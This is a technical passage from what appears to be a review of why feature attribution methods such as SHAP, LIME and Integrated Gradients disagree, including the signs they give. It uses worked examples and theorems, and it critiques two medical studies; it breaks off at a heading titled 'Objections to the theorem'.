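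On news text, signed rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, mainly because the methods ranked words differently. Plain rank agreement, which ignores signs, was also mostly below 0.1. A reversed sign lowers signed rank agreement only for a word that both methods rank in exactly the same place, and there were few such words. The low scores therefore don't show that the methods constantly gave words opposite signs.

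The methods agreed more on which words mattered. The gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, against 0.25 expected by chance. This pair had consistently disagreed on COMPAS, so agreement on tables may be a poor guide to agreement on text. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.11.

Images gave the clearest evidence about signs. The 3% rate of reversed signs between LIME and Kernel SHAP, calculated earlier, comes from explanations that use image segments as features. The rank measures were 0.848 without signs and 0.819 with them, so about 3.4% of the segments that both methods ranked in the same position had opposite signs. The segments were annotated objects and background, so there were far fewer features to rank than with pixels.

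With pixels as features, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the features divide the image. This is plausible, but they compared LIME and Kernel SHAP only on segments and the gradient methods only on pixels, so the difference in agreement may also come from the methods.

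### Two medical studies with opposite findings

Two medical studies appear to contradict each other. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, found that SHAP, LIME and a third method ranked features very differently. Li (2026), in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, found that SHAP and LIME produced the same top three features.

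The third method in the diabetes study was permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the test set and measures how much the model's performance drops. It gives each feature one number for the whole dataset, not for individual predictions, so it can't be part of a sign conflict.

The diabetes study's correlations are inconsistent. The introduction gives a maximum of 0.1086, but the results give 0.24 for SHAP and LIME. The paper also lists each method's ranking of the 12 features, so a reader can recalculate the correlations:

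| Pair | Published correlation | Published p-value | Correlation from the published ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and permutation importance | −0.46 | 0.141 | −0.45 |
| SHAP and LIME | +0.24 | 0.737 | +0.11 |
| Permutation importance and LIME | +0.15 | 0.350 | −0.30 |

The recalculated value for SHAP and LIME is 0.1086, the same as in the introduction. The p-values also fit the right-hand column, since a correlation of 0.24 with 12 features would have a p-value of about 0.45, not 0.737. The correlation between permutation importance and LIME changes sign.

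None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, as Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan acknowledge. With so few features, a correlation of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be moderately positive or moderately negative.

The data cause a bigger problem. The researchers merged 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a telephone survey, and the two sources share only age and body mass index. They filled the gaps with median values, so 71.7% of the people in the merged data were assigned the same blood glucose and the same HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Shuffling a column that is mostly constant barely affects the model, so permutation importance ranks these two features low even though doctors use them to diagnose diabetes.

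The paper's explanation of its largest disagreement doesn't fit its data. SHAP ranks self-reported high blood pressure first, and permutation importance ranks it last. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the SHAP ranking to patients who have high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diagnosed hypertension together. But the survey recorded only the first two and the clinical records only the third, so nobody in the merged data has real values for all three. They attribute the permutation ranking partly to made-up values for 71.7% of people, but blood pressure was missing only for the 28.3% who came from the clinical records.

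They also estimate that their proposed screening system would flag disagreements for 717,000 patients in every million. The system flags everyone without blood test results and nobody with them, so this figure is the share of people who came from the survey, not a measure of how common disagreement is.

Li compared ten models for predicting heart-failure risk on a public dataset of 2,169 patients with 15 features. Logistic regression predicted best, so Li applied SHAP and LIME to it. Both methods gave the top rank to left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

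Two random rankings of 15 features would have the same top three in the same order only once in 2,730 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But it is unsurprising because the model is a logistic regression, in which each feature adds its coefficient times its value to the log-odds. Li calculated SHAP values directly from those coefficients, and LIME fitted a linear model to outputs computed from them. The match mostly shows that two methods can recover the same coefficients from a simple model, although Li treats it as validation of the explanations.

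The dataset's documentation doesn't describe how patients were labelled high-risk. If the labels came from a roughly additive formula, that would help explain why logistic regression beat the more complex models, and it would also make SHAP and LIME more likely to agree.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies compared overall rankings based on unsigned importance, so the contrast doesn't come from one study comparing individual explanations and the other comparing overall rankings. For LIME, Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan used 150 people and Li used 50.

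The choice of measure doesn't explain it either. Applying Li's top-three comparison to the diabetes rankings still shows disagreement:

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood pressure | HbA1c |
| 2 | Body mass index | Age |
| 3 | High cholesterol | Blood glucose |

The two lists share no features. That alone is weak evidence of a conflict, because two random top-three lists drawn from 12 features would share none 38% of the time. But it shows that the two studies would still differ if they used the same measure.

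The models and the data may also affect how often methods conflict. The diabetes study used an ensemble of three tree-based models, which can combine features in ways that a linear approximation misses. Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks compared with logistic regression on both of their tabular datasets. They attribute this to methods having more ways to go wrong when a model is complex.

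A complex model doesn't always lead to disagreement, though. The breast-cancer model that Jansen and colleagues studied also used boosted trees, yet LIME and SHAP usually gave its features the same signs. It had only six features, and none had the same made-up value for most patients. The diabetes study differs from Li's in both the model and the quality of the data, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each difference contributes to disagreement.

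The disagreement may also have a simpler cause. In the diabetes study's proposed system, SHAP explains only the random forest, while the full ensemble makes the prediction. If the comparison of rankings used the same setup, some of the disagreement would come from differences between the two models rather than between the attribution methods.

### What averages and unsigned rankings hide

Neither medical study counted reversed signs, so even Li's perfect top-three match could include sign conflicts. The average ejection fraction in those data is about 55%, and a lower value raises the predicted risk, so SHAP gives the feature a positive value for a patient at 40%. LIME without bins reports a slope, which is negative for every patient. The two methods would therefore conflict on ejection fraction, the most important feature, for every patient below the average. With LIME's default bins, most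 of these conflicts would disappear.

The diabetes study includes a signed LIME explanation for one person, in which HbA1c has the largest negative value and age the largest positive one. It doesn't give SHAP's signs for that person, so readers can't check whether the two methods conflict.

Krishna and colleagues measured feature agreement and sign agreement separately for every pair of methods on COMPAS. Subtracting sign agreement from feature agreement, as for images, would therefore show how many signs were reversed, but their discussion focuses on ranks and overall disagreement.

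An average also doesn't show how conflicts are spread across instances. If the 3% for images came from top-five lists, it could mean that the methods give opposite signs to a single segment in one image in six, or to all five segments in one image in 32.

In the breast-cancer results, LIME and SHAP agreed on the sign 95.4% of the time, averaged over the six features. But someone reading a patient's explanation sees all six features at once. The six disagreement rates add up to 27.4%, so at most that share of patients had at least one feature with opposite signs. The share is at least 12.2%, the disagreement rate for the number of lymph nodes removed, and would be about 25% if disagreements on different features were independent. The rate of genuine sign conflicts is probably lower, given LIME's noise and the minor features involved.

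Conflicts may also be concentrated in the cases where someone acts on the explanation. Suppose a lender denies 10% of applicants, and two methods conflict on 20% of denials but only 1% of approvals. The conflict rate over all applicants is 2.9%, but if the lender explains only its denials, one in five of its explanations has a conflict.

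## Why two methods can give opposite signs

Opposite signs that persist across reruns usually mean the two methods measure different things, and both numbers can be correct. One method may report a slope and the other a contribution. They may compare the instance with different baselines, divide joint effects differently, or treat correlated features differently. Each small model below isolates one of these causes. All attributions are exact unless marked as approximate, so random variation between runs does not cause the opposite signs.

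### Slopes and contributions

Suppose a linear model scores creditworthiness and has a coefficient of 0.8 for standardised income, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For an applicant with an income of −1.5, the gradient is +0.8, because a slightly higher income would raise the score. The SHAP value is −1.2, because this applicant's low income lowers the score compared with an average income.

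*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives the formula used earlier for SHAP values in a linear model with independent features. While income is unknown, it adds its coefficient times the average income to the expected output. Once it is known, it adds its coefficient times the applicant's own income. The difference is the same whichever other features are already known, so averaging over all the orders leaves it unchanged:

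$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]) = 0.8 \times (-1.5 - 0) = -1.2$$

As in the earlier debt and ejection-fraction examples, the two signs differ for everyone with a below-average value, whether the coefficient is positive or negative. If a feature has a symmetric distribution, they differ in half of all cases. With five such features that are independent, all five signs match in only one case in 32. These conflicts can easily reach the top of both methods' lists, because the magnitude of the SHAP value grows as income falls further below average.

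LIME can give either sign, depending on whether it bins the feature. Without bins, it reports the slope of 0.8. With bins, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), its coefficient for a linear model is the model's coefficient times the average difference between the instance's bin and the other bins. If income is normally distributed, this applicant is in the lowest quartile and gets a LIME coefficient of about −1.4.

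Binned LIME can still conflict with SHAP because it gives everyone in a bin the same explanation. For example, incomes are usually skewed, with the average above the median. Someone whose income lies between the two is in the third quartile. If that quartile's average is above the overall average, LIME gives their income a positive number and SHAP gives it a negative one. The number of bins also affects LIME's coefficients. In one experiment in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, switching from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero for an instance with values near the middle of every feature's range, although the model hadn't changed.

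### Different points of comparison

Suppose a model predicts how much extra crop a field will yield from $x$ bags of fertiliser:

$$f(x) = 4x - x^2$$

Yield rises with fertiliser up to two bags and falls after that. A field that received three bags has a predicted gain of 3. Did the fertiliser help?

| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slightly more than three bags | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | No fertiliser | +3 |
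| Integrated Gradients, baseline 2 | Two bags | −1 |
| Straight line fitted evenly from 0 to 3 | Trend over that range | +1 |
| Straight line fitted evenly from 2 to 4 | Trend over that range | −2 |

Three bags are better than none but worse than two, and adding more would make things worse. With only one feature, Integrated Gradients gives the difference between the two predictions:

$$f(3) - f(b) = (b - 1)(b - 3)$$

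The attribution is negative for any baseline $b$ between 1 and 3, zero at 1 and 3, and positive everywhere else.

Even "average" can mean two different things. Suppose the fertiliser amounts in the background data are spread evenly from 0 to 4 bags. The average field received two bags, so Integrated Gradients with that field as its baseline gives −1. SHAP compares the prediction with the average prediction over all the fields, which is about 2.67, and gives +0.33. The signs differ because the model is curved, which makes its prediction for the average field higher than its average prediction.

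The last two rows of the table show how LIME's neighbourhood can determine the sign. For this curve, a line fitted evenly over an interval has the same slope as the curve at the interval's midpoint. The curve is rising at 1.5, the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 3, and falling at 3, the midpoint of the interval from 2 to 4.

Without bins, LIME's software by default draws its altered copies around the average of the training data. Suppose the fields received one bag on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. If the weights follow a bell curve of width $\nu$ around the instance, the weighted copies centre on

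$$c = \frac{3 + \nu^2}{1 + \nu^2}$$

and the fitted slope is $4 - 2c$. A width of 0.5 gives a slope of −1.2, a width of 1 gives 0, and a width of 2 gives +1.2. A setting that few readers ever see can therefore reverse the sign.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows the same effect in a model trained on wine data. As the width varied, the coefficient of one of the four plotted features changed sign. The paper calls this worrying because such coefficients can be large enough to rank among the top features. With very small widths, all the coefficients shrink towards zero. The paper recommends large widths and considers the default satisfactory.

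Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. They separate methods that measure sensitivity from those that measure contributions, and group the contribution methods by baseline.

In the simulated data, one feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds its own value to the outcome. If a model has learned this perfectly, a feature value of 1 has an attribution of +1 with a baseline of zero and −1 with a baseline of the average. The signs differ for every value between 0 and 2, which covers about 48% of cases.

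Koenen and Wright then trained neural networks on simulated data and measured how closely each method's attributions correlated with the true effects. After they standardised the continuous features, most methods gave similar results, because standardising sets the average to zero and so makes a baseline of zero the same as a baseline of the average. Plain gradients were an exception. For continuous features, their correlation with the true effects varied around zero, as one would expect when the effect is linear, since the slope is then the same for every observation.

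The simulations support the claim about baselines, but they measure agreement by correlation, which ignores constant shifts and so can miss sign differences. In the example above, the two sets of attributions correlate perfectly although their signs differ in almost half of all cases. The simulated data also had no interactions or correlated features, so the study couldn't measure how much disagreement those cause.

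### Features that act together

Suppose a model predicts a field's yield from its irrigation $a$ and temperature $b$, both measured relative to their averages and independent of each other:

$$f(a, b) = 3ab - a$$

At an average temperature, extra water lowers the yield. On a hot field, it raises it. For a field with $a = b = 1$, the prediction is 2, and the average prediction is 0. SHAP needs the expected output for each set of known features:

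| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Irrigation only | −1 |
| Temperature only | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

Learning the irrigation first changes the expected output from 0 to −1, an effect of −1. Learning it after the temperature changes the output from 0 to 2, an effect of +2. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(-1) + 2] = 0.5$$

Temperature has an effect of 0 if it comes first and +3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The two Shapley values add up to the prediction of 2.

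Each of the three numbers for irrigation comes from a common attribution method. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot et al., 2024) shows this by splitting a model into parts that depend on one feature and parts that depend on several. Here the parts are $-a$ and $3ab$, which equal −1 and 3 for this field.

| Method | What it counts for irrigation | Result |
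|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, which fixes one feature and averages over the others | Only the feature's own part | −1 |
| SHAP | Its own part and half of the joint part | +0.5 |
| Local permutation importance, which replaces one feature with values from other cases | Its own part and all of the joint part | +2 |

If three features act together, SHAP gives each of them a third of the joint part.

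The signs also depend on how hot the field is. With irrigation still at 1, partial dependence gives −1 at every temperature. The SHAP value becomes positive once $b$ exceeds 2/3, and local permutation importance once $b$ exceeds 1/3, so the two have opposite signs when $b$ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Interactions also affect gradients and LIME. The gradient for irrigation is $3b - 1$, or +2 for this field. LIME without bins gives the same expression, with $b$ replaced by the average temperature of its weighted copies. It therefore gives +2 if its neighbourhood is centred on this field and −1 if it is centred on the average field. Integrated Gradients from the average field gives +0.5, the same as SHAP.

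Laberge and colleagues prove that if partial dependence, SHAP and local permutation importance disagree, the model must contain interactions, provided all three methods fill in missing features from the same cases and ignore correlations. The methods can still agree on a single instance when the model contains an interaction. At an average temperature, for example, the joint part $3ab$ is zero and all three give irrigation −1.

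*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reports a reversal of this kind in a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" lowered the score by itself, yet its Shapley value and its effect when all the other words were present were both positive. The word had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". This makes sense because "but" often introduces a complaint, while here it signals that the complaint is over.

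### Correlated features

Suppose a linear model predicts a patient's risk from treatment intensity $t$ and disease severity $s$:

$$f(t, s) = -t + 4s$$

More treatment lowers the predicted risk, and greater severity raises it. Both features are standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.9 because doctors treat sicker patients more intensively. A patient has $t = s = 1$ and a predicted risk of 3, compared with an average of 0.

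Marginal SHAP sets the unknown feature to its average value of 0, while conditional SHAP sets it to 0.9 times the value of the known one, so a patient with $t = 1$ has an expected severity of 0.9 under conditional SHAP.

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment only | −1 | −1 + 4 × 0.9 = 2.6 |
| Severity only | 4 | −0.9 + 4 = 3.1 |
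| Both | 3 | 3 |

The SHAP value for treatment is the average of its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second:

$$\phi_t^{\text{marginal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(-1 - 0) + (3 - 4)] = -1$$

$$\phi_t^{\text{conditional}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(2.6 - 0) + (3 - 3.1)] = 1.25$$

Severity gets 4 in the marginal version and 1.75 in the conditional one, and the attributions add up to 3 in both. Treatment's +1.25 in the conditional version is positive entirely because of the order in which treatment is learned first. Intensive treatment suggests a severe illness, which raises the expected risk by more than the treatment lowers it. A clinician would be wrong to read +1.25 as meaning that treatment harms this patient.

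With a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional value for this patient is $2.5\rho - 1$, which is positive when $\rho$ exceeds 0.4. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to reverse the sign. At a correlation of 0.9, the two versions give treatment opposite signs for about 95% of patients.

Correlation can make an irrelevant feature look as important as the others. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional effect of learning a single feature's value was about equally large for all four.

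Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining the model and the conditional version for exploring relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Marginal SHAP can show whether a model uses weight or body mass index, for example, which helps with debugging. But it runs the model on unrealistic combinations of values, such as a mildly ill patient with very intensive treatment. This does no harm in a linear model, but in other models the attributions may depend on predictions for kinds of patients who are very rare.

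Conditional SHAP avoids those combinations, but it requires knowing how the features depend on each other. The correlation is known exactly in the treatment example. With real data, an analyst has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate can also change the sign of an attribution.

### What GRANITE proves

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AISTATS conference, combines the last two causes in one framework. It describes an attribution by two choices. The first is masking, or how the method fills in missing features (with a fixed baseline, marginally or conditionally). The second is how much of each interaction the method counts (none, a share or all of it). The paper defines disagreement between two explanations of the same kind as a difference caused by one of these choices.

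Their Theorem 1 covers methods that fill in missing features in the same way but count interactions differently. With $v(L)$ as the expected output when only the features in $L$ are known, the interaction within a set $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |L|}\, v(L)$$

For two features, this is their joint effect minus their separate effects. The theorem states that the difference between two attributions to feature $i$ is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it:

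$$\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i) = \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} \big(w_1^S - w_2^S\big)\, \Delta(S)$$

The weight $w^S$ is 0 for a method that ignores interactions, $1/|S|$ for the Shapley value and 1 for a method that counts them in full. In the irrigation example, the interaction is 2 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 3. SHAP should therefore exceed partial dependence by 1.5, and local permutation importance should exceed it by 3, which matches the results of −1, +0.5 and +2. (The theorem describes the differences in weights as never negative. Its proof defines them by subtraction, so that is true only if the first method counts interactions at least as fully as the second.)

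"Interaction" has a wider meaning here than in the irrigation example. With conditional filling, correlated features can interact in this sense even if the model is linear. In the treatment example, the conditional interaction is 3 − 2.6 − 3.1 + 0 = −2.7. Treatment has an effect of +2.6 when it is learned before severity and −0.1 when it is learned after it, although the model only adds two terms. These opposite signs therefore don't show that the model combines treatment and severity in any way other than addition.

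Theorem 3 covers methods that treat interactions alike but fill in missing features differently, one conditionally and the other marginally. It starts from the difference between the two expected outputs:

$$\delta(S) = v_{\text{conditional}}(S) - v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w_S(X_{\bar S}) - 1)\, f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $w_S$ measures how much more likely particular values of the missing features become once the features in $S$ are known, and the expectation does not condition on $S$. If the features are independent, $w_S$ is 1 and the difference disappears. Otherwise, applying the method's formula to $\delta$ gives exactly the difference between the two attributions.

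In the treatment example, $\delta$ is 3.6 when only treatment is known, −0.9 when only severity is known, and 0 when neither or both are known. Applying the Shapley formula to these values gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(3.6 - 0) + (0 - (-0.9))] = 2.25$$

This is the difference between +1.25 and −1. Herbinger and colleagues use the two theorems to divide the data into regions where explanations agree more closely.

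The theorems leave out many of the methods people compare in practice, including plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME. GRANITE extends a framework by Fumagalli and colleagues, who acknowledge that theirs covers LIME and gradient methods only partly. Of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared, the theorems cover only Kernel SHAP, so they don't fully describe any of the 15 pairs in that study. The theorems also give no formula for a change from one fixed baseline to another.

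Herbinger and colleagues write that disagreement arises solely from interactions and feature distributions, but that follows from how they define disagreement. In the credit model, the two attributions for income have opposite signs even though the model is linear and its features are independent. Koenen and Wright attribute disagreement mainly to baselines, but they simulated data without interactions or correlations. The two accounts are compatible because each study excluded the other's main causes, either through its definition of disagreement or through its choice of data.

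### Features that cancel inside a network

Features can also cancel each other out inside a neural network. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues call this a conflict between features in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2025). A conflict between features is different from a sign conflict, which is between methods, but it can lead to one.

They give the example of a network unit that helps to predict heart attacks. Its first input is chest pain, which raises the risk. The second is pain that gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. The unit computes

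$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0.9 x_1 - x_2,\ 0)$$

For a patient with both symptoms, $0.9 - 1$ is negative, so the output is 0. A small change in either symptom leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero for both. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of no symptoms also gives both symptoms zero, because it raises them together and the second outweighs the first all along the path.

Shapley values do reflect the cancellation, because their calculation includes the output with chest pain alone, which is 0.9. With the same baseline, chest pain gets +0.45 and pain with breathing gets −0.45. Dejl and colleagues would still say that these values underreport the conflict, because without the second symptom the output would be 0.9 higher.

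A zero has no sign, so this isn't yet a sign conflict. It becomes one if another part of the network subtracts $0.1x_1$ from the output:

| Method | Chest pain | Pain with breathing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.1 |

Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution: the treatment of missing features, the reference, the distribution of altered copies, the path, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP use the same baseline here, and both satisfy completeness. They differ only in the path they take from the baseline to the patient. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, while SHAP averages over paths that switch on one feature at a time. Only SHAP uses paths that pass through a patient with chest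 pain and no other symptom.

Dejl and colleagues estimated how common such cancellation is in networks trained on seven tabular datasets. They report that on average 49% of the units in standard networks, and 30% in a type of transformer for tabular data, are involved in conflicts. These figures are rough because they counted every inactive unit with nonzero inputs, even if all its inputs push it down and nothing cancels. The figures also describe units inside the network, so they don't show how often an input feature's attribution has the wrong sign or is missing.

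CAFE gives each feature separate positive and negative scores, so opposing effects don't cancel out in a single number. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much of the cancelled effect to include. At 1, with a baseline of zero, CAFE provably reports cancellation within individual units of standard networks that use a cutoff at zero. On real data, a setting of 0.5 worked better. At that setting, CAFE predicted the effect of large input changes at least as well as any comparably fast method on all seven datasets for standard networks, and better than those methods on five of the seven for transformers.

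### Finding the cause of a particular conflict

Several causes can operate at once and offset each other. For a patient with $t = s = -1$ in the treatment example, the gradient for treatment is −1, marginal SHAP gives +1 and conditional SHAP gives −1.25. The gradient and conditional SHAP have the same sign even though one is a slope and the other reflects the correlation with severity. An analyst should therefore change one setting at a time and record the sign after each change.

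Most of the checks below take little work. The interaction check needs only four predictions when both methods use a single baseline. The correlation check takes the most work because it requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| One method reports a slope and the other a contribution | Multiply the slope by the feature's value minus its baseline value | The product has the same sign as the contribution |
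| The methods use different points of comparison | Rerun one method with the other's baseline or background data; for LIME, also vary the width of the neighbourhood | The sign changes with the setting |
| The feature interacts with others | Move the feature from its baseline to its actual value twice, first with the other features at their baselines and then at their actual values | The two changes in output have opposite signs |
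| The feature is correlated with others | Compute marginal and conditional SHAP for the same output with the same data | The two versions have opposite signs |
| Another feature cancels its effect inside the network | Return the other features to their baselines one at a time and recompute the gradient | A zero gradient becomes nonzero, or the gradient changes sign |

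## What the sign of an attribution lets you infer about the model

A SHAP value measures a feature's contribution to a prediction, not the slope of the output with respect to that feature, so a positive value doesn't directly show that raising the feature would raise the output. Many readers take it to mean that. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a clinical paper that uses SHAP, comes close to this reading when it explains that a positive attribution means the feature generally increases the predicted risk.

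*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, describes a model that predicted a borrower's default with a probability of 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53. The borrower's current balance accounted for 0.36 of the difference. The survey warns that such a number can't be used to say how the output changes when the input changes. You can't infer from the 0.36 whether a smaller balance would have lowered the predicted risk.

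### When the sign does give the direction

For some models, the sign settles the direction once you know whether the feature is above or below its baseline. Suppose the output always rises with the feature, or always falls with it, whatever values the other features have. With a single baseline, each bracket in the SHAP formula compares the output at the feature's actual value with the output at its baseline value, while the other features stay fixed. If the model always rises with the feature, all of these differences have the same sign as $x_i - x'_i$, and so does their average. The same holds for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies $x_i - x'_i$ by an average of positive gradients. For both methods,

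$$\text{direction} = \text{sign}(\phi_i) \times \text{sign}(x_i - x'_i)$$

A positive attribution for a below-baseline value therefore means that the output falls as the feature rises.

With many background cases, the rule is certain to hold only if the instance's value is above all the background values or below all of them. For example, the model could be $f(x) = x^2$ for positive $x$, with background values of 1 and 5. A value of 3.5 is above their average of 3, but its SHAP value is 12.25 − 13 = −0.75, so the rule would wrongly suggest that the output falls as $x$ increases.

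The rule also fails if the model rises in some places and falls in others. The fertiliser model $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ and the straight line $f(x) = x$ both predict a gain of 3 for a field with three bags of fertiliser and 0 for a field with none. With no fertiliser as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give +3 for each model. But a little more fertiliser lowers the first model's prediction and raises the second's, so the agreement between the two methods does not show which way the prediction would move.

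### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that this problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the set of models whose output rises when the feature rises slightly from its present value, and $\mathcal{F}_0$ the set of models whose output doesn't. The reader sees only the attribution $\phi(f)$ and answers "rises" with probability $h(\phi(f))$. The quality of the test is its success rate in the worst case:

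$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)) \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big]$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Random guessing always gives a sum of 1. Theorem 3.3 states that a method that is both complete and linear allows nothing better:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

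A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients or LIME because they aren't complete.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The question must concern the model's behaviour within a limited range around the instance, with some of the baseline outside that range. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the range doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Their results also cover recourse (finding a change that would get someone a better outcome) and detecting spurious features, which a model uses but shouldn't.

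### How the proof works

The proof changes the model away from the instance until the attribution takes any value we choose. Start with a model $f$ and add $c$ times a function $g$ that depends only on feature $i$ and is zero near the instance. Predictions near the instance stay the same. Because the method is linear, the new attribution is the old one plus $c$ times the attribution for $g$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give all of that to feature $i$, since $g$ uses no other feature, and completeness fixes the amount:

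$$\phi_i(f + cg) = \phi_i(f) + c\,\big(g(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g(X_i)]\big) = \phi_i(f) - c\,\mathbb{E}[g(X_i)]$$

The expectation is over the baseline. If the expectation isn't zero, we can choose $c$ to produce any attribution, positive or negative. Repeating this for each feature lets us produce any list of attributions.

Suppose a credit score is 0.8 times standardised income, and income is normally distributed. An applicant one standard deviation above the average has a SHAP value of +0.8. Now add 2 points to the score of everyone whose income differs from this applicant's by more than half a standard deviation. This affects about 76% of people and raises the average score by 1.52, so the applicant's SHAP value falls to −0.72. The applicant's own score hasn't changed, and a slightly higher income would still raise it at the same rate.

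The theorem follows from this freedom. We can adjust a model that rises at the instance and one that falls until both have the same attribution. The reader must then answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. The sensitivity can't exceed $p$ and the specificity can't exceed $1 - p$, so their sum is at most 1.

### How often the signs differ in a simple family of models

A theorem about the worst case leaves open how often the sign misleads. Proposition 3.10 in the same paper addresses this with the models

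$$f(x) = ax^2 - x$$

at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gradient is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. The attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline:

$$\phi = (a - 1) - \big(a\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big) = a\,\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^2]\big) - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

Let the baseline be +0.866 or −0.866 with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its average square is 0.75, so the attribution is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4. When $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time, the gradient is positive and the attribution is negative.

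The result depends heavily on the baseline. With a fixed baseline of +0.866, which has the same average square but a mean of 0.866, the signs differ only about 1% of the time. The proof in the paper's appendix drops the term $\mathbb{E}[X]$, so it implicitly assumes a baseline with a mean of zero. The table compares five baselines.

| Baseline | Attribution | Opposite signs | Rising models with a positive attribution |
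|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at +0.866 | $0.25a - 0.134$ | 1.3% | 96% |
| Fixed at 0 | $a - 1$ | 15% | 51% |
| +0.866 or −0.866, equal probability | $0.25a - 1$ | 31% | 0.01% |
| Fixed at −0.866 | $0.25a - 1.866$ | 31% | Almost none |
| Standard normal | $-1$ | 31% | None |

A baseline of +0.866 works well because it is close to the instance. Over a short distance, the change in the output is roughly the gradient times the distance, so the change and this product have the same sign unless the gradient is near zero. As the baseline moves away, the attribution depends more on the rest of the curve and less on its slope at the instance.

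You would get the same 31% error rate by always answering "falls" without looking at the attribution. In the last row, the attribution is −1 whatever the value of $a$, so it contains no information about the direction. You can't tell this from the error rate alone, which is why the theorem treats rising and falling models separately.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on eight datasets, with ten retrained networks for each and 20 examples. The two tasks were recourse and identifying spurious features. An analyst can check the answers to both by changing the feature and rerunning the model.

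SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better, but not consistently. This fits the theory, which covers only SHAP and Integrated Gradients and offers no guarantee for the other methods. A gradient correctly describes a very small change, but recourse may require a large one. In the fertiliser model, the gradient at 1.5 bags is +1, yet adding two more bags lowers the predicted gain from 3.75 to 1.75.

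Twenty examples are too few to measure a method's success rate precisely. If a method were right half the time, its success rate on 20 independent examples would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Retraining the networks shows how much the results depend on the particular network, but it doesn't make the examples more varied. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary networks than of how common it is.

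### Objections to the theorem

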